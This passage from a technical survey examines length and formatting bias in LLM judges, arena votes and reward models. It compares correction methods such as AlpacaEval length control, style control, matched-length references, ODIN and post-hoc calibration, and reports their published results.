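Asking for detail raised the score by 9 points before style control and lowered it by 2 after. The researchers conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or Markdown. But the adjustment may also go too far. In the third row, asking for Markdown raised the raw score by only 0.4 points but lowered the controlled score by 6.8. Either the instruction made the content worse and the judge missed this because of the formatting, or style control subtracted more than the Markdown had added. The second row is similarly ambiguous, because some of the extra detail was presumably useful, but a developer who relied on the controlled score would see no reason to include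 any of it.

### When length carries quality

The most serious objection to these methods is that they measure an answer's length but not the content of the extra words. Suppose a policy gives the same answers as the baseline on half of the prompts. On the other half, it adds 30 words that are always as useful as the warning about `--hard`. The judge splits evenly on the first half and picks the policy's answer 73% of the time on the second, only because of the added content. The raw win rate is about 62%.

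The policy wins only where its answers are longer, so a regression can attribute the whole advantage to length. The standard deviation of the length differences is 15 words, so the longer answers are two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. A length coefficient of 1.04 and a model term of 0 fit the verdicts almost exactly. The controlled win rate is therefore 50%, as if the warnings had no value.

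Suppose instead that the extra 30 words are padding, and the judge likes the padding just as much. The lengths and verdicts are the same as before, so the controlled win rate is again 50%. Testing the argument for removing length bias requires a measure that can distinguish these two policies, and neither win rate does so here. The raw win rate rewards padding, while the controlled win rate gives no credit for useful warnings.

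Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the verdict, and want to estimate the model's effect that doesn't pass through length. This requires that nothing unmeasured influences both length and the verdict, but useful content influences both. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly. The arena's correction for left-hand answers doesn't have this weakness, because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer more useful.

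The question "what if both answers were equally long?" is also imprecise. If the git answer with the warning had only 15 words, it would have no room for the warning. If the short answer grew to 45 words, the result would depend on whether the new words were a greeting or a warning. The regression doesn't distinguish between these cases. In effect, it assumes that the value of the added words can be separated from the value of the model that added them.

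The correction may remove considerable credit for quality, though how much it removes in practice is unknown. GPT-4 did not favor answers that Hu and colleagues had lengthened with repetition or irrelevant anecdotes, but it strongly preferred answers that covered more. A length coefficient fitted to GPT-4's verdicts would therefore largely measure coverage.

Fitting the length coefficient separately for each model can make the adjustment worse. If a model writes more only when it has something to add, its longest answers will tend to win, so it gets a large coefficient and a large deduction. A model that pads every answer by the same amount may lose little, because its longer answers are no more likely to win.

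### Predicting outside the data

With the constant padder, the regression also has to extrapolate. Suppose a model's answers are on average 400 words longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 100, so nearly all are between 200 and 600 words longer. In the regression, tanh turns 200 extra words into 0.96 and 600 into almost exactly 1.00. The controlled win rate is the regression's prediction at equal length, where this value is 0, but nearly all the data lie between 0.96 and 1.00.

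Over such a narrow range, the length term and the model term are both almost constant, so the data can barely show how much of the model's advantage comes from each. The split then depends heavily on the penalty that protects against truncated answers. That penalty favors attributing the advantage to the model term, so much of the advantage from padding could remain after the adjustment. With a weaker penalty, a few unusual answers could change the estimate a lot.

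The arena is less exposed to this because it estimates one length coefficient from comparisons among many models, some of which write answers of similar length. But using one coefficient means assuming that extra length is worth the same from every model. The adjustment subtracts the average value of extra length across all the models, whether a particular model adds warnings or greetings.

A benchmark can avoid the extrapolation by collecting answers of equal length, though this doesn't show whether the extra content in longer answers is useful. Evaluators who don't have equal-length answers could at least publish how much the model's answer lengths overlap with the baseline's. A controlled win rate is much better supported when the model's answers are sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than the baseline's than when they are always twice as long.

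### Agreement with voters

The main evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval is that it matched the human votes in Chatbot Arena better. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation with the arena from 0.94 to 0.98, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. This supports the method but is not conclusive. Dubois and colleagues themselves call the arena a "silver standard" and note that its voters may judge surface features more than accuracy.

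Correcting a judge for length can raise its agreement with voters whether or not the voters are biased. Suppose the value of an answer doesn't depend on length, but a judge gives length a weight of 0.8 and voters give it 0.3. Reducing the judge's weight to zero narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.3, so agreement improves even though the voters are still biased. Agreement would improve just as much if 0.3 were the correct weight because longer answers really did contain more, but the correction would then remove credit for real quality. The higher correlation suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, but it doesn't show how much weight either should have given it.

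The comparison is even weaker evidence when both sides get the same adjustment. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared their benchmark with style-controlled arena votes on difficult English prompts. The rank correlation was 0.949 before they applied style control to the benchmark and 0.986 after. Removing the part of both rankings that correlates with length and formatting should make them more alike, whether that part reflected bias or quality.

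The choice of votes matters too. Against that same adjusted ranking, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.881, compared with 0.907 for MT-Bench, an older benchmark with no length correction. With only about 20 models, the difference is too small to favour MT-Bench, but AlpacaEval's lower correlation here shows how much its original 0.98 depended on the models, prompts and votes in that comparison. A stronger check would test whether the corrected ranking agrees better with results that don't come from preferences, such as the known answers in SOS-Bench.

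### A test on 137,293 French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) made that kind of check in *What Wins a Vote?*. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner, taken from Compar:IA, an arena the French government launched in 2024. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user could see when voting, leaving out hidden reasoning and anything written later in the conversation. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with style terms to 116 language models, much as the arena does.

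They made two adjustments. The first covers only formatting (headers, lists, bold text, code blocks and emojis). The second, the full adjustment, adds length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, and uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

In the full model, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. Against an otherwise equal answer, that is a 52.0% chance instead of 50%. The associations were stronger for bold text (11.0% higher odds) and varied vocabulary (16.8%). The estimate for length is also uncertain because longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, which makes their separate associations with winning hard to estimate.

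Length mattered much more when answers were short. The same increase was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A correction that deducts the same amount for every extra word would therefore take too little from short answers and too much from long ones. The difference supports the arena's use of relative length and AlpacaEval's use of tanh. We would also expect it if the first additional sentences usually contain something useful and later ones usually don't.

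The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. The live Compar:IA ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, this adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

This is evidence that the adjustment works only if we already know that GPT-5.3 is the better model. To test the adjustment, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The table gives the rank correlations, where a higher number means closer agreement with the benchmark.

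| Benchmark | Models | No adjustment | Formatting only | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

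Adjusting for formatting lowered the rankings' correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of these changes is statistically clear, because few models appear in both the rankings and the benchmarks. The benchmarks also share many models, so they aren't seven independent tests. The data don't show that adjusted rankings measure capability better, and weakly suggest that they may measure it slightly worse.

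The comparison provides less evidence about length itself, because no column adjusts for length alone. The full adjustment also removes the association with varied vocabulary, which could reflect precise technical terms in a good answer. The models that moved most in the live ranking, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, were missing from the Epoch Capabilities Index comparison. Like the knowledge tests in SOS-Bench, these benchmarks don't measure how easy a model's answers are to read.

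By contrast, adjusting for formatting slightly raised agreement with other voters. The correlation rose with all four Arena rankings that the researchers tried, though again none of the changes was statistically clear. A developer who checked the adjustment only against those votes would have seen what looked like a small improvement.

Models with higher unadjusted ratings tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may like formatting for its own sake, or better models may organise their answers more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that votes alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that randomly vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

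### Checking for errors directly

Style control is partly a response to the worry that a long, well-formatted answer will win votes despite being wrong. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that accounts for factual errors directly. For a sample of battles, the system extracts the checkable claims from both answers, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. The ranking combines these results, weighted at 25%, with people's votes.

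Arena argues in its announcement that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", since good communication is part of a good answer. It describes style control as using style as a proxy for hidden errors. Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity with voters. Factuality is therefore a useful second source of evidence, much as Feuer and colleagues' tests with known answers were for judges.

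The average can favour answers that say very little, as precision can in a claim count. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives this as a reason not to rank models on factuality alone. In the git example, the short answer, the padded answer and the one with the warning contain only true claims, so each would beat the wrong answer on factuality. They would roughly tie with each other, so their ranking would still depend on the votes.

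## Comparing answers of equal length by design

Instead of predicting what a judge would say about answers of equal length, evaluators can collect such answers and show them to the judge.

The easiest way is to keep only the existing pairs whose lengths are close, but this selects an unusual set of questions. For example, the invented policy adds a 30-word warning on half of its prompts and copies the baseline on the rest. All the pairs of equal length come from the half where the answers are identical, so the matched win rate is 50% and doesn't reflect the warnings at all. Dubois and colleagues point out that sorting prompts by which model wrote more gives an unstable estimate when one group has few prompts, as happens when a model nearly always writes more than the baseline.

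### References in the same length band

Hu and colleagues avoid discarding prompts by supplying reference answers of several lengths. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the GPT-4 answers whose entropy they measured, which were written to fit bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band.

The team used this to test whether DPO had improved TÜLU 2, a family of open models, or only made its answers longer. Each cell in the table gives the figures before and after DPO.

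| Model size | Average words | Win rate, ordinary reference | Win rate, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% (+4.73) | 5.84% → 9.04% (+3.20) |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% (+6.47) | 8.07% → 13.17% (+5.10) |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% (+8.33) | 10.94% → 17.90% (+6.96) |

With references matched by length, the gain remains at every model size but is smaller by about a third for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest. This reduction may not be due to length bias. Before DPO, the answers averaged about 200 words, so many fell in the shortest band. DPO moved more into the second band, where the references are much stronger, judging by their win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The gain could therefore have shrunk even if every added word had been useful.

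The bands are also wide, so a 210-word answer is compared with a reference from a band that averages 355 words. When GPT-4 was told to be concise, it won only 28% of comparisons with its own references in the matching bands, perhaps partly because its answers were near the bottom of the shortest band.

Matching lengths brought GPT-4's verdicts closer to people's. Hu and colleagues had 25 people judge the same pairs, for three models under three instructions. GPT-4's win rates differed from the human ones by 2 to 5 points with ordinary references, and by about 1 point with matched references. The team also criticises the length-controlled win rate for differing from the human figure by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the people judged answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate estimates the verdict at equal length.

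Matching lengths can hide that an answer is too long, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive, and a model replies with about 600 words. GPT-4 prefers this reply to the ordinary reference of about 200 words, while people prefer the reference. GPT-4 and people agree when the reference is also 600 words, but only because a second long answer has replaced the short one that people liked. The comparison therefore no longer penalises a model for writing 600 words in reply to a yes-or-no question.

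### Word limits in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, argue that many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player, could be answered in a few sentences or several pages. The context usually determines the appropriate length, since someone using a voice assistant wants less than someone at a laptop. The team therefore added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts.

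To set each limit, they took the shortest of three answers to the original prompt, from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. That shortest answer also became the baseline. A model that exceeds the limit loses automatically. If it stays within the limit, a judge compares its answer with the baseline without seeing the limit. For a model that breaks the limit on a share $v$ of prompts and wins a share $w$ of the remaining comparisons,

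$$\text{win rate} = (1-v)\,w$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to recover $w$.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |

Llama 3 70B comes first overall because it obeyed the length limit. Among answers within the limit, the judge liked those from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo best. However, the last column covers a different set of prompts for each model, so the selection problem returns. GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit especially often when the limit was above 200 words.

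Training results also mix quality with obedience. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on pairs that included word limits, where a preferred answer became the rejected one if it was too long. The win rate was 13.6%, compared with 4.6% for ordinary DPO. But violations of the limit fell from 65.8% to 7.1%, and the win rate among answers that obeyed it barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.6%. Almost the whole gain therefore came from obeying the limit, which is useful to someone who sets one but is weak evidence that the answers had better content.

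An upper limit also doesn't make the lengths equal. If the limit is 45 words, the padded git answer passes, and a judge who likes length can still prefer it to the 15-word one. A policy can therefore gain by writing up to the limit.

The 2024 violation rates are out of date, but *LIFEBench* (2025) still found models generally unreliable at following length instructions, particularly for long texts. Performance also varied with the task and the language. *LARFT* (2026) attempts to train models to follow these instructions better, and was tested on targets of up to 4,000 words.

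### Rewriting until the length fits

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used a program to enforce the length of summaries. Four open-weight models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles, aiming for a tenth of each article's length. Only 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts came within 10% of the target, and only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's did. When a draft missed, the model was told by how many words and rewrote it. After five misses, the process restarted with a lower stated limit. All but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually fit.

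Four language-model judges compared the summaries before and after this process. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. Among the rewritten summaries, the longer one won about 57%, and the average gap was about 1 word.

Some of that fall probably reflects reduced bias, but rewriting changed the content too. Most first drafts that missed the target were too short. GLM-4.5-Air's median draft was only 23% of the target length, and the feedback invited the model to add "more important details". A judge who preferred a full summary to one a quarter as long may well have been right, and rewriting removed that difference in content along with any bias. Zarei and colleagues say that their method guarantees length but doesn't guarantee that content is preserved. They found almost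 no correlation (0.03) between the number of rewrites and the strength of the judges' preferences. But they collected no human verdicts and didn't count the claims in each draft, which would have helped to separate reduced bias from added content.

Answers of equal length can also be hard to tell apart. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. When they could declare a tie and had to write an analysis first, their verdicts depended on the order for a median of 43% of pairs on informativeness but only 4% on fluency. The summaries were about equally long but kept different facts, and the judges had trouble deciding which facts mattered more. Each pair should therefore be judged in both orders when measuring a win rate at matched length.

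### Comparing training methods at each average length

Developers may not want to fix the length of each answer, because choosing a suitable length is part of what they are training. *ODIN* instead compares methods by their score-length frontiers, and uses this to test its own correction of the reward model. The developer trains many policies with each method, varying settings such as the KL penalty, and plots each policy's score against its average answer length. If $\Pi_M$ is the set of policies from method $M$, the frontier at length $\ell$ is

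$$F_M(\ell) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_M,\ \bar\ell(\pi) \approx \ell} S(\pi)$$

where $S(\pi)$ is the policy's score and $\bar\ell(\pi)$ its average length. Suppose one method reaches a score of 60 at 220 tokens and 70 at 260, while another reaches 66 at 220. The second method is better at 220 tokens, although the first has the highest score overall.

This takes a grid of training runs. *ODIN* also scored up to three checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from each run. Taking the maximum favours the method with more attempts, because it has more chances to get a lucky score. With 300 prompts, the sampling error on a win score is up to about 6 points, so luck can matter. In the main comparison, the baselines had the larger search, which should have favoured them. *ODIN* also chose policies of similar average length from each method, at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and had eight students compare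 the policies' answers.

Comparing a single policy per method takes less compute. *MaPPO* (2025) tests a variant of DPO that also uses a reward model's scores. For one model, the variant's AlpacaEval win rate was 62.1%, compared with 57.0% for iterative DPO. Its answers were slightly shorter on average, at about 3,100 tokens rather than 3,200, so greater average length can't explain the gain. But with only one policy per method, we can't tell whether iterative DPO could have reached 62% with other settings.

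*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) produces a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity by varying the weights in a mixture, whereas ordinary DPO on mixed data gives one trade-off per training run. In one of its two evaluations, a reward model supplies both the helpfulness and verbosity scores. Bias in that reward model could therefore distort both scores, whereas it could not affect a word count.

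### When one question needs a line and another a page

Average length doesn't show which questions got the short answers. Suppose a test contains the question about undoing a git commit and the question "How do I move our team's old Subversion repository to Git and keep its history?" Subversion is an older version-control program, and a good answer to the second question might take 405 words. Suppose also that two policies' answers have the same average length on this test.

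| Policy | Undo a commit | Move the repository | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 45 words, with the warning | 405 words, all the steps | 225 |
| Uniform | 225 words, mostly padding | 225 words, with steps missing | 225 |

The adaptive policy is clearly more helpful, but both policies have the same average length on the frontier. If the judge simply prefers the longer answer, each policy wins one question and they tie, so length decides both comparisons even though average length is controlled.

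Making the lengths equal on each question can be worse. A 225-word limit would make the adaptive policy cut steps from its second answer or lose automatically. A budget that also sets a minimum would force it to add about 180 words to its first. Both policies would then write about the same amount on each question, and the test couldn't detect that the adaptive policy is better at fitting length to the question. AdapAlpaca doesn't change the answers, but it would compare the uniform policy's 225-word git answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words, which may well be padded too.

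Limits that vary by question are fairer. Yuan and colleagues' limits vary, but they are based on how long three models' answers tend to be, not on how much readers need. They also found that changing only the word limits given to one Llama 3 8B model could move its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so regression doesn't remove the need to choose a suitable length. Evaluators who use a frontier could at least report average lengths separately for questions that need short answers and questions that need long ones.

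### Adding filler and cutting content

Another approach deliberately keeps the lengths unequal and controls what the extra words contain. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five judges compare answers with edited versions of them. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded the answer, from 64 words to 178 on average, with elaboration meant to add no new facts. In 25 others, a program had cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that assesses content should not prefer the expanded answers, but it should prefer the complete answers to the cut ones.

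The filler score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no overall preference. Soumik also measured how often each judge agreed with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The arrows in the table go from results with a simple prompt to results with a detailed one, which includes rubric scores, step-by-step reasoning and each pair in both orders.

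| Judge | Filler score | Chose the complete answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 → +0.56 | 88% → 100% | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.32 | 100% → 88% | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.36 | 100% → 96% | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.28 | 96% → 96% | 65.0% → 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 100% → 100% | 58.0% → 69.5% |

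All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, but with the simple prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly preferred filler. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a preference, since the sampling error with 50 pairs is up to 0.14. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may differ.

The detailed prompt raised the filler score for four of the five judges. Most of these changes are within sampling error, but they are a reason not to choose a judge only by its agreement with people. With the detailed prompt, Claude's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but it went from slightly preferring the shorter answer to slightly preferring the longer one.

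The edits are imperfect. In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so a judge who preferred the original would seem to favour length. Some of the elaboration may also have helped readers. In the other set, cutting 60% of an answer leaves an obvious gap. Removing only the warning about `--hard` from the git answer would be a much harder test, and closer to the losses a length correction might cause.

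Paired edits can distinguish a judge that rewards padding from one that rewards useful additions, which neither a regression on length nor a comparison at equal length can do. But they test the judge, not the policy, so an evaluator could run them first and then use a judge that passes to compare the policies' answers at their natural lengths.

| Protocol | Question answered | Assumption | Known failure |
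|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping pairs of similar length | Which model wins where both happened to write the same amount? | Those prompts represent the rest | Drops the prompts where a model had more to say |
| Reference in the same length band | Does the model use its chosen length as well as the reference does? | References are equally good for their length in every band | Doesn't penalise choosing the wrong length |
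| Word limit in the prompt | Which model answers better within a stated limit? | The limit suits the question | Mixes quality with obedience |
| Enforced budget | Which answer wins once both have been rewritten to fit? | Rewriting preserves what matters | Adds or removes content |
| Score-length frontier | Which training method scores higher at the same average length? | Equal averages make the comparison fair | Hides which questions got short answers, and favours methods with more runs |
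| Filler and cut pairs | Does the judge respond to content or to length? | Filler adds nothing useful, and cuts remove something useful | Tests the judge, not the policy, and crude cuts are easy to spot |

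## Correcting the reward model: methods and results

Most corrections to a reward model treat its score as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

Here $q$ is the part of the reward due to the answer's content, and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$. For the second premise to hold, a correction must remove $b$ and leave $q$ unchanged. For the third, a policy trained on $q$ must write better content. But researchers observe only the sum of $q$ and $b$. If longer answers also tend to be better, researchers can't tell from the scores how much of the extra reward comes from each part, so every method needs a further assumption or new data.

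Teams usually evaluate a correction by measuring the corrected reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences. This accuracy can fall just because the raters favor longer answers and the model no longer rewards length. Most teams also train a policy with the corrected model and report how often a judge prefers the policy's answers. Few test the policy on tasks with ground-truth answers or ask people to compare its responses.

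### A second head that absorbs the length preference

In 2023, Wei Shen and colleagues proposed an early method that trains two reward models together by adding their scores. *ODIN* describes the smaller model as learning the bias and the larger one as learning the true reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of $d$ between two answers means odds of $e^d$ that the rater picks the first, so adding the models' scores multiplies their odds. Researchers call this a product of experts. The developer then trains the policy on the larger model alone.

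*ODIN* put both experts into one reward model in 2024. Its final layer has two outputs, or heads: a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Three losses train them. The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum $r_Q + r_L$. The second uses the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between each score and the answers' lengths, measured across a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

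This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The third loss, $|W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards right angles so that the heads use different features of the answer. Both extra losses would be satisfied if the quality head's weights shrank to zero, so *ODIN* normalises the weights to prevent this.

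The length head is useful even though the developer discards it before training the policy. Length helps predict which answer a rater chose, so training would push a single head to use it. When the length head supplies that part of the prediction, training pushes the quality head less strongly to use length.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. With the ordinary loss, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 and accuracy on held-out preferences was 70.1%. With *ODIN*'s losses, the correlation was 0.01 and accuracy was 69.2%. Since raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, the 0.9-point drop in accuracy seems small.

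Splitting the test pairs by length gives a less reassuring picture.

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the corrected model still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% before the correction. The raters preferred the longer answer in 66%. The model's preference probably remains because *ODIN* removes the correlation between score and length across answers to many different prompts, which can leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

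GPT-4 still judged that the policies had improved. *ODIN*'s score-length frontier was higher than the ordinary reward's at every average length from 210 tokens up, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. The team also tested policies whose responses averaged 230, 245 and 260 tokens on four benchmarks with known answers. The ranges below cover those three lengths.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on the uncorrected reward | Trained on *ODIN* |
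|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 36.9 | 36.7–37.6 | 37.1 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 29.0 | 28.3–28.9 | 28.9–29.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 49.8 | 49.7–50.0 | 49.8–49.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.7 | 33.7–33.9 | 34.6–34.7 |

Only the TruthfulQA score changed noticeably. About half of its rise also occurred with the uncorrected reward, and *ODIN*'s extra gain amounts to six to eight of the test's 817 questions. MMLU and this version of TruthfulQA are multiple-choice, so neither tests the open-ended writing that the reward was scoring. The table is decent evidence that the correction did not damage the model's knowledge, which is all the team had expected.

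The human study is more relevant to the third premise. The eight students compared answers to 60 prompts at each of the three average lengths, with at least three ratings for each pair. They preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths, by a wider margin where the answers were longer. However, one of the guideline's four criteria was "Efficiency and Brevity", under which they had to mark down repetitive or overly detailed content. Answers in a pair can still differ in length when the averages match, so this instruction may explain part of the preference. With 60 prompts, the sampling error on a win score is also up to about 13 points.

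Telling raters to value brevity isn't unreasonable, since padding wastes a reader's time. But it makes the study a test of whether *ODIN* removes padding, and the third premise requires the content to improve too. One of the paper's two sample comparisons shows better content. The prompt asks about a LaTeX command that makes a table cell span five rows. The *ODIN* policy's 96-token response describes the command as creating a cell that spans several lines, while the 285-token response from the policy trained on the uncorrected reward incorrectly describes it as centring a row of five items. In the other comparison, both policies correctly reject a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, and the *ODIN* response differs only in leaving out the pleasantries.

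### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect many scored answers and estimate the average score at each length by local regression. For a 500-character answer, the method takes the third of all answers closest to 500 characters, gives the nearest ones the most weight, fits a straight line through their scores and reads off the line's value at 500. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected score is what remains after subtracting this average:

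$$\hat q(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(\ell)$$

Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If that holds, any trend in the scores with length must be bias. But if longer answers really are better, subtracting the trend also removes the reward for their higher quality.

The four git answers show both effects. The three 45-word answers score 0.4 higher on average than the short one. If that gap is typical for answers of these lengths, the correction subtracts 0.4 more from each of the longer answers than from the short one.

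| Answer | Original score | Score after removing the extra 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Warning | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The wrong answer now correctly ranks last, and padding adds only 0.1. But the warning's lead over the short answer has also shrunk, from 0.6 to 0.2. Any correction based only on length subtracts the same amount for the warning as for the padding, so it can't change the order of two equally long answers.

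On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, calibration raised the average score of 33 reward models by about 3 points. Part of that gain probably comes from the benchmark's bias towards short answers. Huang and colleagues note that always picking the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hardest chat questions. They also multiplied the correction by a constant. A constant of 1 removes the correlation with length, but the average score was highest at 1.4, an overcorrection that would tend to make the reward models favour short answers.

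For the policy test, the team used calibrated scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Each cell in the table gives the value for the original scores first, then the value for the calibrated ones.

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
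| Llama 3 8B | GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

These gains are far larger than sampling error. However, the AlpacaEval baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, so the policies' answers went from longer than the baseline's to shorter. The length adjustment therefore lowered their scores before calibration and raised them afterwards. Without the raw win rates, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge's preferences rather than the adjustment.

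The team also averaged scores on eight benchmarks with known answers, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. Ordinary DPO lowered the policies' averages, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3. Calibration and a simple length penalty both made these losses smaller. Part of calibration's benefit might come from the calibrated pairs changing the policy less, but the experiment didn't check this.

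### Fitting a curve to the bonus

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the estimated curve of reward against length into the reward model's training, whereas local regression corrects the scores afterwards. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. A network with about 6,400 parameters then learns to predict the reward from length alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on preferences again with an added loss, the absolute correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the network can follow whatever length preference remains.

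The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues interpret the curve as the shape of the length bias, but useful content that comes early could also produce it, as it could the similar pattern in the Compar:IA votes. They acknowledge that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length.

On held-out preferences, the correction barely changed overall accuracy but narrowed the gap between pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer and pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. For the reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on the first group and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on the second. By these figures, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the longer answer fell from about 69% to 54%, slightly below the raters' 58%. This correction was much more thorough than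 the one *ODIN* achieved on its own data.

The policy experiments use the reward in several ways, including GRPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. GPT-4 compared each system's answers with those of the supervised model it started from.

| Method | Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Qwen2.5 7B | 638 → 543 | 73.8% → 76.4% | 68.3% → 72.6% |
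| Best-of-8 | Gemma 2 9B | 756 → 534 | 65.8% → 67.8% | 62.9% → 66.7% |
| Best-of-8, more varied preference data | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,627 → 1,595 | 68.7% → 71.7% | 62.0% → 66.6% |
| DPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,089 → 757 | 61.7% → 67.3% | 58.6% → 62.2% |
| DPO | Gemma 2 9B | 1,135 → 773 | 59.8% → 61.6% | 57.4% → 59.5% |
| SimPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 711 → 549 | 58.7% → 58.8% | 53.7% → 55.0% |
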